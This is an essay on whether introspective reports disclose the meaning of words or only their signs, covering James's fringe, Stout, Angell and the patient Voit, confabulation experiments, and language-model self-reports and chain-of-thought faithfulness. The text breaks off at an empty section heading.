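# Whether introspective reports disclose the meaning of words or only their signs

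## Signs, meanings and reports: the terms of the question

Introspection is how people learn about their own current or very recent mental states. An introspective report is a statement by a person or other system about its own current or very recent internal state. Since the late nineteenth century, philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about how much such reports reveal about the understanding of a word. Most people can describe the sound of a word they say silently to themselves, or a mental picture that comes with it, but find it much harder to say anything about the word's meaning. In the last few years, researchers have studied a related question in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which readily produce descriptions of their own workings when asked.

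### One word in two sentences

Suppose a reader meets two sentences, "She took the cheque to the bank" and "They tied up the boat and climbed the bank." Reading silently, she hears the same syllable in her head for "bank" both times. Yet she understands the first as a financial firm and the second as sloping ground beside water, and she probably does not notice that the word is ambiguous.

Suppose someone stops her just after the second sentence and asks what went on when she reached "bank". She can say that she heard the word inwardly, perhaps in her own voice. If a picture came, such as a muddy slope, she can describe that too. She will also say, without hesitation, that she took the word to mean the side of a river. This last statement is harder to explain, because it is not obvious what she consulted to make it. She may have read the meaning off the picture. She may have been aware of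 the meaning itself, with or without a picture. Or she may have looked back at the mention of the boat and inferred what the word had to mean, as any other reader would.

If two uses of a word come with different mental pictures, the pictures could account for the whole difference between them. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher and psychologist William James gave an example in which the pictures may not differ. He compared "What a wonderful man Jones is!" with "What a wonderful thing Man is!" James wrote that the sound on his lips and the picture in his mind may be exactly the same in both, yet he knows as he speaks that the first "man" excludes Napoleon and the second includes him.

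A sign is the sensory item that carries a meaning. It can be a word that someone hears, sees or says silently, or a mental image. An image is a sensory likeness of an object that isn't present, such as the muddy slope in the reader's mind. The meaning is what the sign conveys to the person who understands it. Signs and meanings can vary separately. The two uses of "man" have one sign and two meanings, and one meaning can also have different signs. James pointed out that people can think of the same thing in a definite image at one time and in a symbol at another, and still recognize it as the same thing.

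Images can be quite arbitrary signs. The psychologist Edward Titchener began his lecture *Imagery and Sensationalism* (1909) by describing the picture that came to him whenever he thought about the progress of science. It showed a tide coming in over rocky sand, with eddies in some places and long fingers of water in others. "You will take my meaning, even if you do not see my picture," he told his audience. Nobody could tell from the picture alone that it stood for science.

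### Three senses of "meaning"

Much of the later argument goes wrong because the word "meaning" covers several things. So far it has meant what someone grasps when they understand a word, which differs for the reader between the cheque and the boat.

"Meaning" can also stand for what a word refers to. Two people in different towns may each think "I'll be at the bank", with the same inner sound, the same picture of a counter and the same understanding of the word, yet refer to different buildings. Nothing either of them could find by looking inward settles which building it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, substantially revised 2024) mentions Paul Boghossian's argument that if the content of people's attitudes depends partly on their surroundings, it becomes unclear how they could know that content by introspection.

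A word also has a use, which is the part it plays in what people say and do. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a case in which a word's use differs from its felt meaning. Two people agree on a code in which "tower" means bank. One tells the other to go to the tower, and he goes to the bank, so he has the use right. But the word still feels strange to him, as if it had not yet taken on its new meaning. The opposite happens when someone repeats an ordinary word ten times and it comes to sound like mere noise, although its use has not changed.

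In *What does `Experiencing Meaning’ Mean?*, the philosopher Laurence Goldstein collects many such cases from Wittgenstein's late writings, including the difference between "March" as an order and "March" as a month. He thinks the experiences are real and hard to describe, but grants that they are exceptional, and that people may use hundreds of sentences, and mean every one, without experiencing a meaning. If that is right, a person who reports no feeling of meaning is not reporting a failure to understand.

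### What a report can get right

People learn some truths about themselves without introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers ordinarily require at least that introspection produce judgements about the mind rather than the outside world, about one's own mind only, and about the present or the very recent past. The reader who inferred the meaning of "bank" from the boat would not meet the second condition, because she could use the same inference to learn how a stranger took the word. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, likewise distinguishes introspection from perception and from the senses by which people know the state of their own bodies.

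Many philosophers want more than this minimum. One further condition, which not everyone accepts, is that introspection detect a state that was already there. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who says silently, "I am saying to myself in silent inner speech, 'haecceities of applesauce'", with no idea beforehand how the sentence would end. The speaker knows the statement is true, but it is true only because making it produced the inner speech it describes, so the report is accurate without detecting anything that was already there.

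A report can be accurate about three separate things: that something occurred, what its content was, and what part it played in causing a choice, an answer or a laugh. A reader might correctly report that something odd happened at the word "bank" but be unable to say what. She might also correctly report that she took the word to mean a riverside, yet be wrong that this was why she stopped reading.

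The evidence against human self-reports is strongest for reports of causes. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people in a shopping centre why they had chosen one pair of stockings over others. Position in the display had influenced the choice, but the shoppers did not mention it, and they denied it when the experimenters suggested it. In a companion study with Nancy Bellows, participants judged a supposed job applicant and said which facts had influenced them. Their answers closely matched the guesses of outside observers, which led Nisbett to conclude that the participants also relied on general theories about what influences people. Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports of causes, but they thought that people could know their current sensations and attitudes with near certainty.

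Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, and on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the face they had turned down. Participants noticed the switch only 28% of the time. Some of those who missed it justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had. One man said he had picked the face because he loved blondes, when he had picked a woman with dark hair. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a sincere-seeming report based on what is plausible rather than on the state it describes. Only 13% of the explanations on undetected trials were such clear cases, so the study does not show that people always invent their reasons. But the experimenters found no systematic difference between explanations of switched choices and explanations of real ones on a wide range of measures,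 including confidence and specificity. Fluency and conviction are therefore poor guides to whether a report comes from the state it describes.

Philosophers can reply that introspection doesn't cover the causes of a choice, and that people may still be reliable about what they are thinking now. That reply seems fair, but it leaves open whether people can observe a word's meaning at the moment they understand it or instead work it out.

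### The possible answers

James answers that the meaning is felt but hard to inspect. For him, the difference between the two uses of "man" is a positive feeling. It belongs to what he called the fringe, the dimly felt relations and tendencies that surround the clear parts of a thought. The reader knows what she means by "bank" while she reads it, but she cannot hold that awareness still and describe it as she can describe the syllable. An opponent will ask how anyone can be sure of a feeling that nobody can hold still to examine. James relies on examples in which everything else stays the same and the speaker still knows the difference.

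Others held that people grasp meaning directly and the sign only second. The British philosopher G. F. Stout took this view, as did Hoernlé (1907) in *Image, Idea and Meaning*. *The Place of G. F. Stout’s “Thought and Language” (1891)*, a historical study, credits Stout with a new theory of signs and a new conception of word meaning. Ordinary reading lends the view some support, since people who have just read a newspaper story can usually say what happened in it but seldom what words it used. If they were attending mainly to the meaning all along, it is puzzling that a careful observer would ever report only sounds and pictures.

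Titchener held that careful observers report sensations and images because there is nothing else to find. In his view, what people call the meaning of a word is, in the trained adult, either further sensations and images (a faint picture, a tightening in the throat, a scrap of inner speech) or a habit that no longer enters consciousness. A group of psychologists at Würzburg disagreed and reported imageless thought, which is awareness of a meaning without any sensory image of what is meant. In a stronger version of the claim, even images of words are absent. The two sides could not settle the matter by observing more carefully, and behaviourists soon cited such disputes as a reason to abandon introspective psychology.

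A more radical answer is that the search was misconceived, since meaning is not an item in consciousness. Wittgenstein's example also uses the word "bank". Someone says "Wait for me by the bank", and the listener later asks whether the speaker meant this bank as he said the word. The question refers to a definite time, but on Wittgenstein's view it is not about an experience at that time. Pictures and feelings may accompany the word, but they are not its meaning. If so, a person who looks inward and finds only signs has not missed anything. The difficulty for this answer is the felt difference that James described, which Wittgenstein did not simply deny.

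The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives signs the main role. He accepts that people can introspect inner speech and visual imagery, but argues that they know their own beliefs, desires and similar attitudes by interpretation, as they know other people's. His view suggests that the reader hears the syllable, perhaps sees the slope, has the boat in view, and interprets so quickly that the result seems simply given. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who defends a related view, draws a comparison with a chess expert who just sees that a move is strong and is unaware of the theory behind the judgement. The comparison explains how interpretation could feel like direct access, but does not show that interpretation is what happens.

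### What a language model does with "bank"

A language model has a sequence of internal states that researchers can record, though it has no inner voice to consult. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "bank" is usually a single token. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector for "bank" is the same in both of the reader's sentences.

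The vectors then go through a stack of layers. At each position, each layer mixes in some information from earlier positions and transforms the result. "Cheque" therefore changes the vector at "bank" in one sentence and "boat" changes it in the other, so the two vectors for "bank" start out identical but differ in later layers. The numbers computed in the layers are called the model's activations. The model uses the last of them to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds.

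The token can safely be called the sign, but calling the activations the meaning assumes too much. That the activations differ between the two sentences is a fact about computation, and it does not show that the model grasps or is conscious of anything. Experiments on self-report do not depend on showing this, since they require only an internal state, a statement about that state, and some way to compare the two.

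The statement alone is very weak evidence. Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a vast amount of mostly human writing, which is full of people describing their own minds in diaries, novels, psychology textbooks and online arguments. A model that predicts such text well will produce "the word was on the tip of my tongue" in the right places whether or not anything in its activations corresponds to it. Developers then train the model to answer questions, including questions about itself, so its fluent denial that it has inner states is no better evidence than a fluent description of them.

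Asking the model which "bank" it had in mind and getting the correct answer does not help either, because anyone can see the boat in the text. A convincing report would have to show privileged access, meaning information about the system's own state that an observer with the same inputs and outputs does not have. The report has to depend on the particular state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report even if the visible text were the same. Depending on activations in general is not enough, since every token a model produces does. Researchers can at least try to vary a model's state while keeping the text fixed, which nobody can do at will with a human reader. In concept injection, for example, they add a vector associated with a known concept to the activations and ask the model what it notices.

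Many current models also write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Although it looks like a transcript of thinking, it consists of tokens like any other output. The reasoning may be sound and still leave out what led the model to its answer, as the shoppers left out the position of the stockings. An explanation is called faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, and a reader cannot judge faithfulness from the text alone.

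## James: meaning is felt at the margin and escapes inspection

James thought that people are conscious of what their words mean, and he had an explanation for why they so often fail to find the meaning when they look for it. He published both ideas in "On Some Omissions of Introspective Psychology" (*Mind*, January 1884) and reprinted much of the article in "The Stream of Thought", the ninth chapter of the *Principles* (1890). The title refers to omissions by psychologists in the tradition of Locke and Hume, who described the mind as a series of separate ideas, each a sensation or a faint copy of one. James thought that they had listed the items that are easy to observe and ignored most of what goes on between them.

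### Where thought rests and where it moves

James compared thought to a bird that alternately flies and perches. He called the resting places the substantive parts of thought. A sensory image usually occupies them, such as a picture or an inwardly heard word, which a person can hold in mind and examine for as long as she likes. The transitive parts are the passages between resting places, in which she is aware of a relation or a change. When a reader takes in "They tied up the boat and climbed the bank", the sound of "bank" and any picture of the boat are substantive, while her sense that "and" adds a second action to the first is transitive.

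James insisted that the transitive parts of thought are conscious. He thought people have a feeling of "if" and a feeling of "but" just as they have a feeling of blue or of cold. He argued that if feelings exist at all, and things really stand in relations to each other, there must be feelings through which people know those relations.

That argument is weak by itself, because it works only if people know relations through feeling. The opponents James called Intellectualists denied this and said that we know relations through pure thought, which they placed on a different level from any feeling. The Sensationalists concluded that no feelings of relation exist, and some of them, like Hume, also denied the reality of most relations. Although the two groups disagreed about nearly everything else, both had looked inward for a feeling of relation and found none, so James had to explain how so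 many competent observers could have missed it.

### What happens when someone looks

Suppose someone wants to observe her feeling of "but" in the sentence "I would come, but I am ill." The feeling lasts only while her thought is moving from the first clause to the second. If she stops at "but" to examine it, the movement ends and the feeling disappears. She is left with the last word she pronounced, as James put it, "with its function, tendency, and particular meaning in the sentence quite evaporated". If she finishes the thought and then looks back, the conclusion is so much more vivid than the transition that it obscures the transition. Either way, she reports a substantive part of her thought.

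James compared the attempt at introspection to catching a snowflake in a warm hand, or grabbing a spinning top to find out how it moves. He also likened it to brightening a gas lamp in a hurry to get a look at the dark.

James thought that language makes the error worse. People have names for things but very few for transitions, and they tend to assume that what has no name does not exist. If they mention a transitional state at all, they call it a thought "about" whatever it led to.

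People also put into a report what was never in the thought, which James called the psychologist's fallacy. Someone who has just thought that the pack of cards is on the table may say, when asked, that she was thinking of the pack, of the cards in it, of the table and therefore of its legs. But knowing that tables have legs doesn't mean that the legs were in her thought. James wrote that memory makes either too little or too much of a thought once it has passed, and that the best we can do is repeat the sentence that expressed it. He admitted that accurately reporting a thought that never had a sentence is beyond introspection.

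This is a large concession from James, who held that meaning is felt. The best report he could recommend is a repetition of the signs, in the hope that whoever repeats the words will have the same thought again.

James's argument shows that meaning could be conscious and still be missing from careful reports. An observer who finds only the sound of "bank" has not shown that the sound was all there was. But the same argument could be used to excuse a failure to find something that never existed. James complained that doubters who challenge him to produce a transitive state are as unfair as Zeno, who asked in what place a moving arrow is and took the lack of an answer as proof that it doesn't move. We have other evidence that arrows move, though, since they reach their targets. James needed evidence of that kind for the feelings he described, and he tried to supply it with examples.

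### Forgotten names and unspoken sentences

James's best-known example is the forgotten name. A person tries to recall the name Spalding, and nothing that sounds like it comes to mind. Yet if someone suggests "Bowles", she rejects it immediately. James described her state as an active gap, and he claimed that the gap left by Spalding feels different from the gap left by Bowles.

James himself raised the objection that until a name comes to mind there is only the effort to recall it, and one such effort should feel like another. He seems to tell the efforts apart by labelling them with names that, on his own description, are not yet there. He replied that people can describe the difference only by borrowing the missing names, but that a state can exist without having a name, and that feeling that something is absent is quite different from feeling nothing.

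James's reply shows only that two such gaps could feel different, which is less than he claimed. Rejecting "Bowles" proves that some process in the person can tell a wrong name from the right one, but not that she feels the difference. Her memory might compare the names outside awareness, leaving her aware only of the result. James added that the rhythm of a lost word may linger, or a hint of its first vowel or consonant. People do seem to have such experiences, but a word's rhythm and first sound are parts of the sign rather than its meaning.

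James's example of the intention to speak bears more directly on meaning. Before a person says something, she has a definite intention to say that particular thing, and James found hardly any words or images in this intention. If she lingers over it, words come to mind and replace it. But she accepts some of these words and rejects others, so she must have had something to compare them with. James estimated that "a good third of our psychic life" consists of such previews of thoughts not yet put into words, though he offered no measurement.

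James offered reading aloud as similar evidence. People reading a page aloud for the first time mostly stress the right words, which they could not do without some anticipation of how each sentence will continue. After "no more", for example, they expect a "than". James took this anticipation to be a felt foreshadowing of the sentence. But he also remarked that a reader who could not understand four ideas in a book may still read it aloud with every sign of intelligence. If so, correct stress comes from a grasp of grammar and is poor evidence that the reader feels the meaning.

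James knew that a rival theory could explain most of these cases. On that theory, one image calls up another so fast that people later believe they felt the second one coming. The first image really does tend to call up the second, on this view, but only an outside psychologist could know that. In James's simplest and perhaps best example against the theory, three people in turn say "Wait!", "Hark!" and "Look!", and each word puts the hearer into a different state of expectation before anything has appeared. James wrote that probably no one would deny that some conscious difference remains if we leave out the sounds of the words and the different bodily postures. Some people did deny that anything remains in such cases, including Titchener, who claimed to find sensory images even in his own feeling of "but".

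### The fringe

James introduced the terms "fringe", "psychic overtone" and "suffusion" for the influence of a faint brain process on thought that makes a person dimly aware of relations and objects. A violin and a flute playing the same note sound different because each also produces higher tones that the listener does not hear separately. James supposed that, in a similar way, the brain processes for words just spoken and words about to come are partly active while the process for the present word is at its height, and that they change what it is like to hear or say that word.

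Thomas Maguire, a philosopher in Dublin, thought the fringe was a kind of glue between separate sensations, and joked that one might as well construct the universe out of oysters by plaiting their beards. James answered that the fringe is part of what a person is aware of, and that she is aware of things in their relations, some of which are dim.

He then used the fringe to explain how a word's meaning depends on its context. A word alone has what he called a static meaning. For a concrete word such as "table" this consists of images, and for an abstract word such as "fallacy" it consists of other words, as in a definition. In a sentence the same word has a dynamic meaning, which James said is usually only the fringe, a feeling that the word suits or does not suit its context and the conclusion. He thought this explained how Hegel could declare pure being identical with pure nothing. The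 words "being" and "nothing" are alike in calling up no image when taken alone, but nobody who uses them in a sentence mistakes one for the other.

The French writer Victor Egger argued that words make ten or twenty times more noise in consciousness than their sense does, and that the sense comes before or after the words but not with them. James accepted that the words are louder, but held that the whole idea is normally present with every word of an understood sentence, with one part more prominent at each moment. In "The pack of cards is on the table," the cards are more prominent near the beginning and the table near the end.

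James's claim that understood words never come without their meaning is hard to accept without qualification, given one of his own footnotes. In it, he recommended silently repeating another person's speech, word for word, as a way to separate the words from the sense, and noted that the meaning then often comes in pulses, after a clause or sentence has ended. For a moment, then, a person can have the words without the sense. James could reply that she has not yet understood them, but that would make his claim true by definition.

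If James is right about the fringe, the images people readily describe reveal little about what they are thinking. He imagined several people reasoning from the same experience to the same practical conclusion, one in English words, another in German words, and others in visual or tactile images. He wrote that they have had substantially the same thought, although each would be astounded to see the scenery in another's mind. A friend of his could not picture his breakfast table but simply knew that it had seated four and had a white cloth, a butter-dish, a coffee-pot and radishes on it. To James, this knowledge seemed to consist entirely of verbal images, so even here he did not find meaning without signs.

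### Nonsense that passes for sense

James was interested in sentences that seem to mean something but don't. The eighteenth-century writer George Campbell had asked in his *Philosophy of Rhetoric* why writers and readers so often fail to notice nonsense. He answered that words for related things appear together so often that people come to feel a connection between the words themselves. James concluded that readers generally assume a sentence makes sense if its words belong to the same language and vocabulary and its grammar seems normal.

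James remembered a newspaper report of some athletic exercises in which birds sang in the trees that morning, "making the air moist, cool, and pleasant". Every word suits a description of an early morning, and James supposed that the hurried reporter and many of his readers missed that birdsong does not make air moist. He also quoted from a 784-page book, recently published in Boston, that seemed to him entirely nonsense, and he wondered whether the more obscure passages of Hegel seemed reasonable because of their familiar vocabulary and recurring sentence pattern.

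He also made up the opposite case, a meaningful sentence that sounds like gibberish because its words are out of order: "Elba the Napoleon English faith had banished broken to he Saint because Helena at." Rearranged, the words read "The English banished Napoleon to Saint Helena because he had broken faith at Elba."

These examples suggest that the feeling of meaning follows the fit between words at least as closely as it follows what the words convey. James described listeners who pay so little attention that they get no idea of what a sentence means, yet can still tell which word belongs and correct a reader who says "casualty" instead of "causality."

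A reader who said that the sentence about the birds made sense to her would be reporting her feeling truthfully, but she would be wrong to conclude that she had understood a coherent statement. Nobody could learn from her report what she had taken the sentence to mean. James thought it impossible to draw a line between sense and nonsense by introspection, since even the wildest words in a dream may make sense to the dreamer if he does not doubt that they belong together.

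Still, these are anecdotes, and James did not count how many readers were fooled. The newspaper sentence also has some meaning, since its readers get birds, trees and cool air from it and miss only that the parts don't combine. It shows that a sentence can feel more meaningful than it is, which is enough to make the feeling a bad guide, but it doesn't show that a sentence with no meaning can feel meaningful.

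### Whether the fringe is the meaning

James often wrote as if the fringe were the meaning. The significance of an image, he said, "is all in this halo or penumbra that surrounds and escorts it". For that to be true, the fringe has to differ whenever the meaning does. For example, the fringe of "man" has to differ depending on whether the word includes Napoleon.

To explain why nonsense passes for sense, James described the fringe differently. Its most important element was now a feeling of harmony or discord, of thought going in a right or wrong direction. That feeling could be the same whatever a person is thinking about. One reader may take "bank" to mean a riverside and another a financial firm, and both may feel that the word fits perfectly, so neither can know from that feeling which meaning they have in mind.

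James used the same word for both a specific awareness of what a word means in its sentence and a general feeling that the words go together. His nonsense examples show that the general feeling isn't reliable evidence of meaning. They don't count against the specific awareness, but the evidence for that awareness was always weaker than the evidence for the general feeling.

In *Fringes and Transitive States in William James' Concept of the Stream*, Daniel argues that the fringe and the transitive parts of the stream are different things, though many readers treat them as the same. On this account, a fringe is an incomplete relation and has very little meaning by itself. Any word could connect with a great many things, most of which never come to mind. Once the context supplies the other end of a connection, a transitive state with a definite relation replaces the fringe, and the word gains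 its meaning from that context.

Daniel's reading is tidier than the theory James wrote. It fits the forgotten name well, since that gap is a relation with one end missing, but it is harder to reconcile with James's statement that the total idea is the fringe of each word "as spoken in that sentence".

There is also the possibility that nobody feels the meaning and that people infer it. A woman finds that she can reject a wrong name, correct a badly chosen word and put her sentence another way. She concludes that she must have had a meaning in mind. Asked whether "man" in her sentence included Napoleon, she works out the answer then and believes that she knew it all along. James would reply that she knew it as she spoke. But he also taught that memory adds to a thought and takes away from it, so her recollection cannot settle the matter. His account of why introspection fails counts against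 the very testimony that he needed for felt meaning. (Hoernlé had a different complaint, that James puts meaning in the wrong place.)

### A modern defence

The cognitive scientist Bruce Mangan has done most to revive James's idea of the fringe. *Meaning, God, Volition, and Art* (Mangan, 2014) focuses on James's feeling of right direction. Mangan calls this "rightness", the feeling that something makes sense or fits together, and treats it as a signal.

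Mangan's main demonstration is a paragraph that most readers find baffling, though each sentence is in plain English. It begins by ranking newspapers above magazines and the seashore above the street. It then advises starting by running, not walking, and remarks that birds rarely come near, that rain soaks in quickly and that a rock can be used as an anchor. Once readers learn that the subject is a kite, the paragraph immediately makes sense. The letters on the page have not changed, and Mangan concludes that the change in the reader's experience was in a feeling with no sensory content. An opponent could object that the reader's imagery may also have changed, since the word "kite" is likely to bring a picture to mind, and the demonstration controls only the printed signs, not the mental ones.

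Mangan also cites how a repeated word turns into mere noise, as in Wittgenstein's example. He takes this as evidence that a feeling of rightness normally accompanies every understood word, and that people seldom notice it unless it is unusually strong, as at the word "kite", or disappears.

According to Mangan, the feeling of rightness is useful because consciousness can hold very little at a time, while the brain handles a great deal of relevant context outside consciousness. The feeling indicates how well the present contents of consciousness fit that context. A reader who reaches the word "kite" feels that all the sentences will fit, and this feeling implies details that it does not contain. Mangan strongly suspects that she does not go back and check the sentences one by one.

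He uses this to explain why attention cannot catch the fringe. Clicking a computer icon opens the file it stands for. If clicking only enlarged the icon, nobody could open the file that way. Similarly, he argues, attending to a fringe feeling normally brings up the information it stands for, which then replaces the feeling. When a name is on the tip of the tongue, this process has stopped partway.

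That improves on James because it gives a reason to expect such a state to be hard to inspect, without relying on anyone's failure to inspect it. But it is still an argument from what would be useful. A brain could also retrieve words using entirely unconscious cues, and the comparison with the icon would apply just as well.

May (2004), in *An information processing view of fringe consciousness*, objected to an earlier version of the theory, arguing that if rightness measures how well processing is going, some process has to observe it. The theory then risks putting a small observer inside the head, whose own understanding would need explaining. Mangan could avoid this by saying that the signal affects what a person thinks next without anything reading it, much as a thermostat switches on a boiler. But then it is less clear why the signal has to be felt.

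Even if Mangan is right on every point, someone who reports rightness is reporting that things fit, and she would report the same feeling after solving a riddle about an umbrella. To say what the paragraph means, she has to say "kite". If she turns her attention to the feeling, his theory predicts that words and images will replace it. *The sensation of making sense*, another commentary on Mangan's theory, objects to calling such feelings "non-sensory" because this treats consciousness as something that could be separated from sensation. It compares his view with Antonio Damasio's work on how feeling depends on the body. If the feeling of meaning is a bodily sensation, an observer who reports it has found another sensation that accompanies the word.

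## Stout and Hoernlé: meaning is grasped directly and the sign is secondary

Stout agreed with James that people are conscious of what words mean, but he argued in *Analytic Psychology* (1896) that understanding a word is a kind of consciousness in its own right, rather than part of a dim border around the words. "An imageless thought is no absurdity," he wrote, except to people who are used to regarding the mind as a picture gallery or a magic-lantern show. He was thinking of someone who hears a word and plainly understands it, although she pictures nothing, or only something unrelated.

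Two years later he called this understanding "a specific mode of consciousness" and added that it varies with the object a person is thinking of. It is therefore more informative than a general feeling that the words fit together. On Stout's view, two readers who understand "bank" differently are in different conscious states, even if both picture nothing and feel equally sure that the word fits.

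### Words and substitute signs

In "Thought and Language" (*Mind*, 1891), Stout distinguished words, which help people think of their meanings, from what he called substitute signs, which spare people from thinking of what the signs mean.

Algebra has good examples of substitute signs. Suppose a shopper knows that two loaves and a £1 jar of jam cost £5 in total. She writes *x* for the price of a loaf and 2*x* + 1 = 5 for the whole purchase, with the price of bread in mind. Then she subtracts 1 from each side and halves both sides. For these steps *x* could stand for any other quantity, and she need not think of bread again until she reaches *x* = 2, so *x* is a substitute sign during the calculation. The word "loaf" in "I need a loaf" is different, because she uses it to think about bread.

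Hobbes had held that people use much of their language automatically, and Stout disapproved. On such a view, people handle most words as the shopper handles *x* in the middle of her sum. Stout could accept that this happens when someone recites a familiar prayer and still deny that understanding consists of this. But James's example of the man who reads a difficult book aloud with all the right stresses suggests that automatic use and understanding can look the same from outside. The shopper may be able to say when she stopped thinking about bread, but she knows this by introspection, whose reliability is in dispute.

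Stout did not treat a word's meaning as fixed before its use. According to *The Place of G. F. Stout's "Thought and Language" (1891)*, he based his account of the meaning of words, sentences and discourses on apperception, a term psychologists used for taking in something new by means of what one already has in mind. He used this account to criticize the German linguist Hermann Paul, who had distinguished a word's usual meaning (roughly, what it ordinarily conveys) from its occasional meaning (roughly, what a speaker conveys by it on one occasion).

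### Angell looks for the missing images

The American psychologist James Rowland Angell, in *Thought and Imagery* (1897), accepted Stout's starting observation that people usually understand a word in a sentence without any definite image of its object. But he thought Stout should have looked for the imagery in the clause rather than the individual word, because people take in a clause more or less as a whole, much as they take in a word without going through its letters.

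Angell described what he found in himself when he listened or read. He inwardly heard a shifting mass of words, with one important word usually standing out and bringing "a tingling sense of irradiating meaning". If the sentence came to a full stop, fairly definite images tended to follow. Between one group of images and the next, he noticed slight strains in the muscles of his chest, neck and face. James had thought these transitions contained feelings of relation, but Angell found bodily sensations there.

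Angell also tried to explain why others overlooked the images. He said that most of them are images of words, which a reader can hardly tell from her perception of the words on the page. Each word also has so many associations that they can block one another and leave her for a moment with the bare word. As a test, he suggested that readers stop and reflect on what they have just read, and said that a cloud of images comes at once.

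Angell was also collecting reports of the images people have when they use a concept. The great majority of his respondents found some. He attributed the few exceptions to poor training in introspection, or to a failure to recognize the image because it was mixed up with present sensations. One person he knew, whose imagery was mostly of movement, thought of "equation" largely through muscular strains that settled into a balance. Angell gave no figures, and his survey could hardly have counted against his view, because he treated a failure to find an image as the observer's mistake.

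He also objected on theoretical grounds that the mind gets its materials through the senses, and he could not see where else a further kind of awareness might come from. He compared such an awareness to one of Kant's noumena, something beyond all possible experience, appearing among phenomena.

One of Angell's own examples is a problem for the view that the meaning is the image. When he used the concept of justice, he sometimes saw a statue of Justice and sometimes only heard the word. He meant justice both times, so neither can have been what he meant. Angell accepted this. He regarded images as a medium for "the function of meaning a definite thing" and saw no reason for the medium to stay the same. He and Stout disagreed instead about whether a person is conscious of that function or only of the images that perform it.

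### A man who had to see blood to know that it was red

Stout, in *Reply to Professor Angell's Criticism of Analytic Psychology* (1898), began with a patient called Voit, whom a Dr Wolff had described the year before. Voit understood speech well enough to follow instructions accurately, but he could not say what colour a meadow is or how many legs a horse has unless he could see one.

Voit's trouble went beyond finding the right words. When asked the colour of leaves, he could not point to the green tablet in a row of coloured ones. When the questioner pointed to it and asked whether leaves were like that, he said "Perhaps", and he said the same about the blue, yellow and red tablets.

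He could, however, go and find out. Asked about the colour of trees, he went to the window and said "Green" as soon as he saw a tree. Asked about the colour of blood, he looked helplessly round the room for a while, then pressed a pustule on his hand until it bled, and answered "Red". He could name a piece of sugar and say that it was white, but he had to put it in his mouth before he could say "Sweet". He watched someone run their fingers up and down a mirror and still could not say whether it was rough or smooth until he had touched it himself.

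Yet Voit dealt normally with things he could see. He sat on chairs, and he picked up a glass with drink in it and drank. Stout concluded that what Voit saw had a practical meaning for him. Since the bare sensation was not that meaning, and Voit could not call up images to supply it, Stout saw no other possibility than that Voit grasped the meaning without images.

This argument works by elimination, but it leaves out dispositions, which Stout himself believed in. These are lasting after-effects of experience that are not themselves experiences. In *The Groundwork of Psychology*, a textbook he finished in 1903, Stout (1922) gave the example of recognizing a man today because one met him yesterday, without having thought of him in between. A disposition of that sort might be enough to make Voit raise a glass to his lips. He could then have used the glass correctly without being conscious of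 any meaning.

Voit's searches are harder to explain in this way, because people have no habit of squeezing pustules when asked about colours. He had to know what blood is and where he could get some, and he acted on that knowledge while unable to recall what blood looks like. So a person can use a word's meaning intelligently without being able to picture the thing, which is good evidence against any theory on which understanding "blood" consists in picturing it. It is weaker evidence that Voit was conscious of the meaning, since intelligent searching might also depend on processes he was unaware of. Stout also did not claim to know that Voit had no images at all. He wrote of a "great impairment (if not total absence)" of the activity of forming ideas, and he was relying on another man's description of a single patient.

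Before Voit pressed the pustule, he could have said almost nothing about how blood looks, tastes or feels. Anyone who judged his understanding by what he could describe would have badly underestimated it.

### What the opening notes of a tune mean

Voit's case involves objects as well as words, and Stout meant his theory to cover both. He thought meaning arises wherever a creature is engaged in one continuous activity, such as searching, eating or listening with interest. Each stage leaves a trace. The traces combine into what he called a cumulative disposition, which changes the effect of whatever comes next.

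For example, when someone hears a tune for the first time, the earlier notes give each new note a place in the whole, so it sounds different from the same note played alone. Stout called this contribution primary meaning, and it does not depend on having heard the tune before. Acquired meaning comes with repetition. Once she knows the tune, she recognizes it after a few notes, and those notes stand for the rest.

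Stout, in *A Manual Of Psychology*, expressed the difference in letters, using *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for four successive items and *m* for the meaning that earlier items contribute. The first time through, *a* has nothing before it, *b* comes with a contribution *m*₁ from *a*, *c* with *m*₂ from *a* and *b*, and *d* with *m*₃ from all three. The listener therefore experiences the series as *a*, *bm*₁, *cm*₂, *dm*₃. When the series begins again, *a* revives the disposition that the whole series left behind, so she now starts from *am*₃. The first note sounds the same as before but has acquired a meaning.

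Stout found the same thing in the multiplication table. If he began, "Twice one is two, twice two", a hearer who knew the table would know what followed without going through it.

Stout applied the idea even to a newly hatched chick, in an example from the zoologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. The chick, which pecks at every small object, seizes a cinnabar caterpillar and drops it in disgust. The next time it sees one, it looks at it suspiciously and does not peck. According to Stout, the sight of the caterpillar now means the disgusting experience and can take its place in guiding the chick. He compared this to a five-pound note, which people accept instead of five gold sovereigns although the note does not contain them. In the same way, a word can have its meaning without an accompanying image of its object.

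The banknote comparison makes meaning look much like substitution, but Stout told Angell that "mere substitution" was no true account of it. The two statements are consistent if meaning comes before substitution. A listener can do without the rest of the tune because the opening already means the rest to her. The substitution is then a result of the meaning and cannot also constitute it.

An opponent can reply that the caterpillar means something to the chick only in the sense that the chick has changed its behaviour. It is hard to see how Stout could prove otherwise. The tune is a better example for him, because most people know what it is like to recognize a tune suddenly, and few would say that they heard all the remaining notes in their heads then. But this example relies on people's accounts of their own experience, and a sceptic may say that they recognized the tune through an unconscious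 process and felt only a sense of familiarity.

Stout went further and claimed that meaning came before ideas. He held that creatures grasped the meaning of what they perceived before they could call up images of absent things, and that images are a later, more explicit form of the same grasp. Meaning, he wrote, unfolds into images "as the seed unfolds into the plant". This was his answer to Angell, who had asked where an awareness without images could come from.

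### Understanding as one part of a larger state

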